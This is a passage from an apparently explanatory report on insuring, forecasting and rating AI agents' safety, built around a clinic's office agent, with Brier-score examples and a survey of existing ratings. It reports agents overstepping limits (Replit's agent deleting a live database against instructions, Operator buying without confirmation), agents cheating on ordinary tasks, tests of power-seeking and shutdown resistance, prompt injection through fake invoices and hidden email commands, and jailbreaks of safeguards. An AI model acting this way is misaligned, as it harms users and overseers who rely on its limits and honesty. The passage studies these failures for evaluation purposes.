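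If the clinic's insurer adopted such an exclusion, the policy might not pay when the agent's advice injures a patient. The fake invoice would usually fall under crime or cyber insurance. But payment fraud cover is often written for cases where a criminal deceives an employee, and it may be unclear whether deceiving the employee's software counts.

Specialist insurers have moved in the other direction. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering cover for AI failures through the Lloyd's market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, has agents audited against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers cover to companies whose agents pass. This resembles Karnow's registry, but it is private and voluntary, and its policies have limits.

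Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 4.8 percent chance a year of losing $4,000 to a fake invoice. The expected total is $192,000. If the clinics' losses are independent, the total will stay below $250,000 in nearly every year, so a premium of $250 per clinic roughly covers the claims. Now suppose instead that there is a 4.8 percent chance a year that one invoice fools every clinic's copy of the agent on the same morning. The expected total is still $192,000, but about once in 20 years the insurer owes $4 million.

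The insurer could charge more or refuse cover, but it could also require every clinic to have its bank enforce the $200 daily limit on unconfirmed payments. If the limit works and each clinic notices the fraud within a day, the same attack costs at most $200,000. The insurer could check that limit much more easily than it could predict which invoice will fool the agent.

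## Measuring how well an agent's behaviour can be predicted

An insurer can't tell which invoice will fool the clinic's agent. The vendor may know more, and a rater can check whether it does. Before a test, the vendor writes down how likely the agent is to fail on each task. The rater then runs the agent and compares the forecasts with the results. The forecasts could also come from an outside expert, a separate computer program or the agent itself.

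### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if failures happen as often as predicted. For instance, about 10 percent of tasks given a 10 percent chance of failure should fail.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the clinic's agent fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks. A vendor that knows this rate from experience can forecast a 10 percent chance of failure for every task and be perfectly calibrated, but the clinic can't tell from these forecasts which tasks are more likely to fail.

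The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, also rewards a forecaster for telling tasks apart. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the forecast is always a 10 percent chance of failure, each of the 100 failures adds 0.9², or 0.81, and each of the 900 successes adds 0.1², or 0.01. The total is 90, which divided by 1,000 gives a score of 0.09.

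Now suppose a second forecaster has noticed that the agent struggles with emails that ask for several things at once.

| Kind of email | Tasks | Forecast | Failures | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 800 | 2% | 16 | 15.68 |
| Several requests | 200 | 42% | 84 | 48.72 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 64.40 |

This forecaster scores 0.0644. Skill measures the improvement over a baseline, which here is the forecaster who knows only the average:

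Skill = 1 − 0.0644/0.09 ≈ 28%

Perfect forecasts would score 100 percent, and a negative score means the forecasts were worse than predicting the average failure rate every time. A score of 28 percent is very useful to the clinic. If the receptionist checks the 200 emails with several requests, she finds 84 of the 100 failures, compared with about 20 if she checked 200 emails at random.

A second agent might also fail on 100 of 1,000 tasks, but with no pattern that anyone can find. Its best forecaster would score 0.09, and the receptionist would have to check about 840 emails to find 84 of the 100 failures. The two agents have the same failure rate, but the first is much more predictable.

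The Brier score also gives vendors a reason to forecast honestly. If the true chance of failure is p and the vendor forecasts f, its expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. In the example, a vendor that forecast no failures would score 0.1, a skill of −11 percent.

The score has two weaknesses for safety. It counts a double booking as heavily as a missed heart attack, so a rater should score serious failures separately. Rare failures also barely affect it. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, a vendor that always forecasts no failure loses only 0.01 percent in skill.

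Researchers also often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the forecaster gave a randomly chosen failed task a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every failed task above every successful one gives 1. The second forecaster above gets about 0.86. Doubling all its percentages would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

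### Forecasting from the task

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and rated each question by how often an average person would expect to fail it. The models failed more often on harder questions, but with few exceptions they also made mistakes on the easiest ones, where people tend to assume AI can be trusted. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Later models declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead, and people checking the answers to difficult questions frequently overlooked the errors.

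Those models are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason not to base a rating on which tasks people find easy. An earlier paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined predictability for the combination of task, system and user. By that definition, the clinic's agent could be predictable with one receptionist and less predictable with another who writes vague instructions.

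In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences, rather than on a single scale of difficulty. For each of 15 models, they then trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer correctly. In the version published in Nature (2026), they report that the language model's ratings agreed with the consensus of five people about as well as the people agreed with one another.

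The programs had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new kinds and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy, the figure developers usually publish, would give the same forecast for every question, which yields an AUROC of 0.5. The drop to 0.75 matters for a general office agent because clinics will give it work that nobody tested it on. The drop could be larger for agents, since few of the 20 benchmarks involved the kind of work they do.

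Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the method, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be an AUROC. In the 2025 paper, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar kinds of task and 0.85 on new ones, and for Llama-3.1-405B it was 0.87 and 0.84. The difference matters because a useless forecaster can have high accuracy. In the clinic example, a forecaster who predicts that no task will fail is right 90 percent of the time.

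All these scores measure an AI system together with its forecaster. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that ranks these pairs, so a developer can move up by finding a better forecaster or training a more predictable model. A low score might mean only that the vendor chose a poor forecaster, so a rater comparing agents should use the same forecaster for all of them or let each vendor supply its best one.

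### Asking the agent

The cheapest way to forecast whether an agent will complete a task is to ask the agent, but its forecasts are usually too optimistic. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could distinguish tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks before starting them. Their estimates exceeded their actual success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

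Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If an agent's forecasts are always 20 points too high, the vendor can subtract 20. This doesn't help if the forecasts fail to separate the tasks the agent will complete from those it will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the forecasts of a small agent without special training had an AUROC of 0.56 at the first step of a task, where 0.5 is chance. With its randomness switched off, the agent forecast exactly 50 percent every time in a small test.

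Rabanser and colleagues ask for the agent's confidence after it has finished, which should be easier. Their predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.43 to 0.84 for 15 agents. The score has no baseline, so agents that succeed more often tend to score higher, whether or not their confidence is informative.

For the airline customer-service tasks, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 60.3 percent and a predictability score of 0.695, so the Brier score was 0.305. Forecasting a 60.3 percent chance of success every time would have scored 0.239. GPT-5.2's confidence therefore had a skill of about −27 percent, and a user would have made better forecasts by ignoring it and using the average success rate. By the same calculation on the tracker's overall figures, at most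 three of the 15 agents have positive skill. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but most of the agents score much worse than the baseline.

### Why the same task can go either way

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often fail at tasks they can solve. They measure this with outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successes when an agent repeats a task. Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds in half its attempts at every task.

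How consistently an agent behaves limits how well anyone can forecast its failures. Suppose the agent has a 42 percent chance of failing on each attempt at any of the clinic's 200 emails with several requests, and a 2 percent chance on each of the others. No forecaster can then expect a skill above 28 percent. But if the agent always fails on 84 of the 200 and never on the other 116, a better forecaster could still find out what separates the two groups and achieve a higher skill.

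The formula for consistency also gives the limit. A forecaster who knew each task's true failure rate would have an average Brier score of (1 − consistency)/4. GPT-5.2's consistency on the airline tasks was 0.795, which gives a score of 0.051, or about 0.064 after correcting for only five attempts per task. The best possible skill was therefore about 73 percent. Chance explains only a small part of the agent's poor result, and a better forecaster might have done much better on the same runs.

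However, that forecaster would mostly be predicting which tasks fail. It is much harder to predict which attempts at a given task fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A forecaster who knows only these two rates has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 attempts, but can't tell which attempts at either task will fail.

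The team then analysed more than 150,000 recorded runs. Over 99.9 percent of the comparisons behind a typical AUROC were between runs of different tasks or by different agents. A forecast based only on how often each agent failed at each task could reach 0.945. When the team compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, programs that used the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing. Stopping bad runs early would be worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents.

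*Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise found that early signs of uncertainty don't predict failure in long research tasks. An agent that seems lost halfway through may try a different search and recover. Failures are probably even harder to predict in longer jobs. Anthropic found that models' failures vary more from one attempt to the next the longer they reason or the more actions they take.

A rater could therefore tell the clinic which kinds of email need a person, but it shouldn't promise to warn the clinic when the agent starts to go wrong on a particular email.

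Forecasts can also fail because conditions change slightly, a problem Rabanser and colleagues call a lack of robustness. They rephrased each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, and changed the format of data such as dates. Most models handled broken tools and new formats well, but some were much more sensitive than others to rephrasing. If the vendor wrote all its test emails in one style, its forecasts may be too optimistic for patients who write differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that agents' rankings also change with the sample of tasks and with who or what judges the results.

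### Forecasting rare behaviour

A vendor that has never seen a particular failure has no failure rate to forecast from, and a clean result on an ordinary test only puts an upper limit on the rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to get more information from the same test messages. The method measures how likely each message is to produce the bad behaviour, even if that chance is tiny, and then how the risk of the worst messages grows with sample size.

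Suppose the vendor does this with the clinic's emails. The riskiest email in 100 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of getting a dangerous reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will keep falling by the same proportion each time the number of emails grows tenfold:

| Number of emails | Exponent | Chance of a dangerous reply to the riskiest one |
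|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 50 |

A vendor that sent each of its 1,000 test emails once would probably have seen no dangerous replies. But the forecast is that among 100,000 emails, one will draw a dangerous reply about once in 50 attempts. The forecast comes from fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest messages, plotting −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of messages, where p is the chance of the bad behaviour.

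They tested the method on Claude models with requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

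A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the vendor's 1 in 50 could be anywhere from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500. The researchers also forecast at most about a thousandfold increase, and they assumed that later messages would be the same kind as the tested ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the related question of how likely at least one message in a large batch is to exceed a chosen level of risk.

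### The share of incidents named in advance

Forecasts for individual tasks leave out failures that no test included. A second measure covers these by using incidents that occur after release. The vendor publishes a list of hazards before the sale, and after a year the rater calculates the share of serious incidents that were of a type on the list. If the agent has caused 24 serious incidents and 18 were of a listed type, the share is 75 percent.

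The figure is rough because it is based on only 24 incidents. Even if they were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 55 to 88 percent.

Vague categories are a bigger problem, because "may take an unwanted action" would cover all 24 incidents and give a perfect score. "May pay an invoice whose account number has changed" covers fewer, but the clinic would know what to check. A rater could require each entry to include the action, the person it harms and the conditions that make it likely, and could have people who don't work for the vendor match incidents to entries.

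The rater could also compare the vendor's list with a baseline, as with the Brier score. Suppose a generic list for any office agent covers 15 of the 24 incidents, and the vendor's list covers three of the remaining nine. The vendor's skill is then 33 percent, which is a fairer measure of how well it knows its own product.

The share can also fall when a vendor makes its product safer. Suppose the vendor takes precautions against the hazards on its list and prevents 15 of the 18 incidents it had named. Only nine incidents remain, three of them named, so its share falls from 75 to 33 percent even though patients and clinics are much better off. The rater should therefore also count the named failures that a safeguard stopped, if the vendor can prove them with logs.

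Nobody seems to publish such a figure for AI agents yet. The closest is a table by Rabanser and colleagues that matches three real failures to tests that could have given warning. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers conclude that testing could have identified each weakness before release. But they chose the tests after the failures, when it was much easier to see which ones mattered, and a hazard counts as named in advance only if it is on a list dated before the failure.

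This measure is closer than the Brier score to the legal idea of foreseeability because, like that idea, it concerns kinds of harm. But a hazard can be legally foreseeable even if the vendor left it off the list or gave it a low probability. A vendor that predicts a 2 percent chance of a missed emergency may be perfectly calibrated and still be liable when one happens.

### Where forecasts stop working

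A forecasting record covers only the tools the agent had when the record was made. If the clinic later lets its agent order medicines, the vendor has no record of how the agent does this, and its record with invoices may be a poor guide. A rater could limit the published score to a named set of tools and mark any other tool as untested.

Other agents create a similar problem, but the clinic may not notice it. A clinic with 50 suppliers could soon be dealing with an agent from each, while the vendor may have tested the clinic's agent against only three. Any supplier can change its agent overnight, and the clinic's agent may then behave differently even though nobody has changed it.

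Adversaries are a worse problem because they react to the forecast. In the worked example, the clinic checks the 200 emails with several requests and lets the other 800 through because only 2 percent of those fail. A fraudster who learns this will send a short email with one request. The failure rate among the unchecked emails then rises because the clinic trusted the forecast. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, so neither set of results shows how accurate forecasts remain against a determined attacker.

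Hazards that nobody has imagined can't appear on a vendor's list or in a set of test tasks, but the vendor can still forecast how many serious incidents will fall outside its list. If it forecasts one in a year and six happen, the rater has good evidence that the vendor doesn't understand its product well enough, though by then the incidents may have harmed six clinics.

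## How existing AI safety ratings are calculated

A buyer choosing an office agent in December 2026 could find many AI safety ratings, but few of them cover agents. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, better known as AILuminate, grades the models behind chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the companies that make the models, and the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, rates products that children use. MIT's *ImpactBench* gives models a "nutrition label". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts countries into tiers by how prepared they are for AI risks.

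| Rating | What it grades | Evidence | Form of the grade | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | A chat model, with or without a filter | Replies to 12,000 secret prompts | Five grades, Poor to Excellent | Version 1.0, still current in mid-2026 |
| AI Safety Index | A company | Public documents, test results and a survey | Letters, A+ to F | July 2026; twice a year |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | A product | Experts' trials | A risk level | Product by product |
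| ImpactBench | A model | 48,540 simulated conversations | A one-page label | October 2026 |
| Frontier AI Safety and Governance | A country, on one indicator at a time | Laws and official records | Tiers, S to D | November 2026; yearly |

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies, universities and nonprofits, grades AI models, including those of several member companies. For an official test in English, it sends a model 12,000 secret prompts meant to draw harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. Specially trained language models judge the replies, and people check a small percentage of them (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025).

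The grade depends mostly on how the model compares with a reference system, which combines the results of two of the safest small open-weight models. If the reference system gave 120 harmful replies, or 1 percent, the grades would be as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Harmful replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1 percent | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Under half as many as the reference | 12 to 59 |
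| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 360 |

A model with 55 harmful replies would get a Very Good. But with another 12,000 prompts of the same kind, chance alone could move its count to anywhere between about 40 and 70, so it might get only a Good. The model could also drop to Good if the judging models made mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless replies, its count would rise to about 115 and the reference's to about 180, making its count 0.64 times the reference's. Wrongly flagging harmless replies in this way pulls every model towards the middle grade.

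In the first published results, none of the 15 models from 2024 got an Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a Very Good, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got a Good, and OLMo, a small open model, got a Poor. Mistral Large got a Fair by itself and a Good with a filter that checked its output, so a buyer needs to know which version the grade covers. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, from MLCommons, counts 109 models tested across MLCommons' safety and security benchmarks. In February 2026, MLCommons also announced a simpler risk label for non-specialists in its plan for an assurance programme.

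AILuminate tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, with no tools, so its ratings are of little use in judging the clinic's agent. Even its medical category is a poor fit, because it treats medical advice as harmful mainly if the advice lacks a disclaimer. A reply that told a patient with chest pain to wait might therefore pass if it added "talk to your doctor".

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain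 grades to get each company's overall grade.

Anthropic ranked first with a C+. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so this example uses hypothetical ones. If four experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B, B, B- and C+, those grades would be worth 3.0, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.3 points on the American scale. The average would be 2.75, which is a B-. The remaining steps use the published grades.

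| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These points average 2.55, but the institute published a score of 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding, since a domain average of 2.75 appears in the table as a B-, worth 2.7. Anthropic got a C+ overall because 2.66 is below the 2.7 required for a B-.

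All nine companies' overall grades fit this practice of rounding down. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, six companies would get a higher grade. DeepSeek and xAI would no longer fail, and Mistral would be the only company to fail. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+.

The overall grade also depends on how the categories are weighted. Existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, counts for a sixth of the total. Without it, Anthropic's points in the table would average 2.80, a B-. On current harms alone, the Chinese company Z.ai got a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta's overall score was 50 percent higher than Z.ai's. A clinic buying a booking agent might reasonably care more about current harms than about the overall grade.

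The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, and acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety. Companies often disclose little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few publish results on responsible AI benchmarks. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, but xAI would probably have done badly anyway, since the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

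### Risk levels for children and the nutrition label

The Youth AI Safety Institute has experts test a product in long conversations, including deliberate attacks and situations typical of young users. It rated the chatbot Grok an unacceptable risk in January 2026, Claude a moderate risk in March, and Google Search's AI features an unacceptable risk in July. One of its complaints about Google was that users can't avoid the AI features, a problem that a test of the model alone would have missed.

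The institute's list of ratings gives a one-sentence reason for each level but no pass rate, so parents can't see from the list how close Claude came to a different level. The institute plans to develop repeatable automated tests, which would make it easier to rate a product again after an update.

ImpactBench already tests AI models through automated conversations. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the MIT-led team behind it collected 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks. The measures cover harms, such as flattery, and benefits, such as helping users think for themselves. The team then ran ten models through 48,540 conversations in which another AI system played a user who pushed back.

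Each model had 4,854 conversations, which works out at six per measure, half with a simulated teenager and half with an adult. If a model passes all six, its true failure rate on that measure could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The overall results are much more precise because they draw on all the conversations.

The models showed the desired behaviour in 69 percent of the tests for benefits, but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53 percent of the tests for harms, and in 16.3 percent of those for harms to learning and skills. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 started by asking a stressed student for ideas but ended up writing the essay.

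The label covers both benefits and harms. This is useful because the models' scores differed by up to about 16 points on benefits but by nearly 39 on harms. Averages can still mislead, since the models were slightly more careful with teenagers than with adults overall, but on one measure of emotional dependence they were 20 percentage points less likely to avoid cues such as promising to always be there when talking with teenagers. The site publishes the transcripts, so readers can check such results.

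### Country tiers and government labels

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. For each country, researchers checked 130 facts in public records, such as whether it has a national AI strategy. They then used fixed rules to assign a tier on each indicator. On laws and policies, the tiers are:

- **S:** a general AI law, duties for general-purpose models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical standards, and a penalty or ban on a specific product
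- **A:** at least one AI law, rule or pending bill, and at least one penalty, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product
- **B:** at least one AI law, rule or pending bill
- **C:** a national strategy and ethical standards
- **D:** anything less

A country with a pending bill and one investigation therefore gets an A, while a country with a comprehensive law that its regulators have never used gets a B. That seems too generous to the first country. But the rules are public, so anyone can check or dispute a tier. The conference also doesn't combine the tiers into an overall score, so it doesn't have to decide how much each indicator should count.

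About two-thirds of the countries reached tier S or A for setting standards, but only about a fifth did for controlling deployment. To reach either tier for deployment control, a country must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. The US order against Fable would seem to count, even though the public evidence suggests it was a mistake. A high tier is therefore evidence that a government can intervene, but not that its interventions are wise.

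Government labels on AI products tend to state facts or confirm compliance rather than give a grade. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but these don't indicate whether the model is safe. The EU's CE mark will show that a high-risk AI system complies with the rules for such systems, which don't apply yet.

A US rule for health-record software came closer to a nutrition label. From January 2025, makers of certified software had to give users up to 31 facts about each predictive AI tool they supplied, including how the developer had trained and tested it. Doctors still had to judge from those facts whether a tool was safe. The health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement in December 2025.

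### Ratings for agents

MLCommons has also designed a rating for agents. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of levels that an agent moves up separately for each kind of task. The table gives examples of these levels for the clinic's agent.

| Level | What the agent has to show | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Early tests suggest it may be able to do the task | It does well on a research benchmark for office work |
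| R1 Capable | It gets ordinary cases right | It books the slot that the patient asked for |
| R2 Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks | It refuses to rank job applicants |
| R3 Confidential, controlled, robust | It protects data, asks for consent and copes with unusual cases | It asks before making a large payment |
| R4 Secure | It resists attacks | It ignores commands hidden in an email |
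| R5 Reliable | It explains its actions and behaves consistently | It treats a rephrased email the same way |

In December 2025, no task had clearly moved beyond R0, though running a vending machine was close. The team looked at how often agents could complete airline, shop and phone-support tasks four times in a row. This is demanding, because an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has only about a 66 percent chance of four successes in a row. Agents have improved much since then, so the results are probably out of date.

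MLCommons would develop the tests for a level only after an agent had reached the level below. This saves a lot of work, and the team argues that people are unlikely to care whether an agent is secure if it can't do the job. But a clinic might use an agent that gets 85 percent of bookings right if a receptionist checks them. The agent could still send one patient's test results to another, and nobody would have tested it for that under this plan.

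*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well a developer has built an agent, giving each released version between zero and seven stripes. Language models score 40 capabilities, such as control over consequential actions, from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turn the scores into stripes. The strength of the evidence is recorded separately, so a buyer could see whether a high score came from independent tests or only from the developer's documentation. The team tried the method on 30 public projects, using only their code and documents, and revised the rules after seeing the first results. The stripes are therefore a promising check on design, but they don't show how often an agent makes mistakes.

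Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures agents' behaviour and publishes percentages instead of grades. One of its benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. Gray Swan reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. This gives the clinic's vendor good reason to test the model carefully, but the vendor's own instructions and tools could raise or lower the rate.

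### Why raters disagree

Mistral Large got a Good from AILuminate when it had a filter, but the AI Safety Index gave Mistral an F and the lowest score of the nine companies. AILuminate tested a 2024 model's replies, while the Index graded the company, which in 2026 had no full safety framework and hadn't answered the survey. The scales also differ, because a Good means that a model is roughly as safe as the best small open models, whereas the Index's experts used absolute standards. The raters may agree more than their grades suggest, because the Index also criticised Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks.

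The Index gave Google DeepMind a C, while the Youth AI Safety Institute rated Google Search's AI features an unacceptable risk. Both ratings could be right, since a company can test its models fairly well and still offer children an unreliable feature.

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a preliminary A, with a score of 81, but the Index gave Anthropic only a C+. EuroSafeAI tests models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful actions. The Index's experts also considered Anthropic's military work and its retreat from a commitment to pause development, which testing Claude's answers would not reveal.

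Claude Sonnet 4.6's A also depends heavily on one easy component. Its score of 81 matches the simple average of its three published sub-scores, 74, 100 and 68. All of the top five models scored 100 on the same component, so it raises their grades without distinguishing between them. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would average 71.

Ratings sometimes differ because raters set up their tests differently. Gray Swan's attacks got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse in 1.4 percent of attempts. With its safeguards off, the same model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network every time. A customer of the public product needs to know how well the safeguards work, while a government worried about someone stealing the model also needs to know what the model can do without them.

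The Index gave xAI an F, and the Youth AI Safety Institute rated xAI's chatbot, Grok, unacceptable. Because the two ratings use such different methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than either grade alone, although both may partly reflect the same publicised incidents.

These differences let vendors choose the grade that suits them. If the clinic's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the vendor could truthfully advertise the A and leave out Anthropic's C+. The clinic could not learn from either grade whether the agent pays fake invoices.

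### How closely ratings measure foreseeability

None of these ratings compares a developer's forecasts with what its product later did. The Index comes closest to the legal idea of foreseeability, because one of its indicators covers whether a company looks for risks systematically, for example by modelling threats. This measures how hard a company tries to foresee harm, but not whether it succeeds. AILuminate's 12 hazards are also named in advance, but they are the same for every model, so a good grade doesn't show that the developer understands its own product.

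The Index also measures predictability to a small extent. One of its nine indicators for current harms is a group of benchmarks that covers, among other things, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If all nine indicators had equal weight, the whole group would make up less than 2 percent of a company's overall score. Princeton University's reliability tracker for agents gives this kind of predictability much more weight.

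The top level of McGregor and colleagues' ladder includes "Be Predictable", which means that an agent shouldn't change its actions because of irrelevant details, such as how a customer phrases a request. That would help the clinic, but an agent that paid every fake invoice could pass, because it would be consistent. Any rating of foreseeability would also depend on reliable incident records, which are still scarce. The World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

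## Building a rating for safety and foreseeability

No published rating seems to combine an AI agent's safety with how well people can foresee its harms. Rabanser and colleagues come closest by scoring both safety and predictability. They average predictability with consistency and robustness but leave safety out, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. Their predictability score concerns the agent's own confidence rather than what its vendor expected. *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, by Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, applies the legal idea of foreseeability to autonomous systems, particularly self-driving cars, but doesn't rate products.

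Such a rating makes economic sense. Herbosch argues that well-informed buyers reward developers for better products, but a developer that can't fully predict its system can't fully inform its buyers. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, adds that developers are best able to find out how a system might cause harm but currently have the least incentive to do so. A public foreseeability score would give them an incentive to investigate.

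The rating below, for the clinic's agent, is an illustration. Its test results, weights and cut-offs are invented.

### Step 1: Define the product

The rating applies only to version 4 of the agent, with:

- one named version of the model and one set of standing instructions
- access to the inbox, the calendar and the bank account, and no other tools
- a $200 daily limit on unconfirmed payments, which the bank enforces
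- permission to answer patients' emails about symptoms without a nurse reading the replies
- ordinary clinics as users, each with about 10,000 bookings, 24 fake invoices and 52 emergency emails a year

The rater scores each task separately. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act through their users' accounts, argues for certifying these agents task by task. Permission to summarise messages, for instance, shouldn't automatically include permission to send them.

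### Step 2: List the hazards and weight them

Rabanser and colleagues give each breach of the rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity. To get the safety score, they multiply the chance of a breach by the average weight of the breaches and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 40 wrong bookings of low severity in 10,000 tasks. Its score is 0.9990. If it also misses a heart attack, the score falls to 0.9989, because a missed heart attack has the same weight as four wrong bookings.

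Weights in dollars allow a much larger gap between harms. A wrong booking costs the clinic about $5 of a receptionist's time. A fake invoice costs at most $200 if the clinic notices it within a day. If one missed emergency in 50 leads to a death, and the regulator values a death at $10 million, each missed emergency costs $200,000 on average, as much as 40,000 wrong bookings. Weights of 0.25 and 1 also set an exchange rate between harms, and a much stranger one than dollar weights do, although many people dislike putting a price on a death.

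A real list would be longer and would include sending test results to the wrong person and getting into computers the agent has no right to use.

### Step 3: Score safety from the evidence

For each hazard, the rater takes the highest failure rate that the tests can't rule out and calculates how much harm it would do at one clinic in a year:

H = highest plausible failure rate × occasions a year × cost of each failure

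Safety score = 100 − 25 × log₁₀(H/100)

Scores can't go above 100 or below 0. If the evidence shows that the possible harm is at most $100 a year, the agent gets 100 points. Each tenfold increase in possible harm lowers the score by 25 points, so it reaches 0 at $1 million a year.

| Hazard | Failures in tests | Highest plausible rate | Possible harm a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking | 40 in 10,000 | 0.52% | $260 | 90 |
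| Paying a fake invoice | 0 in 60 | 5% | $240 | 90 |
| Missing an emergency | 0 in 200 | 1.5% | $156,000 | 20 |

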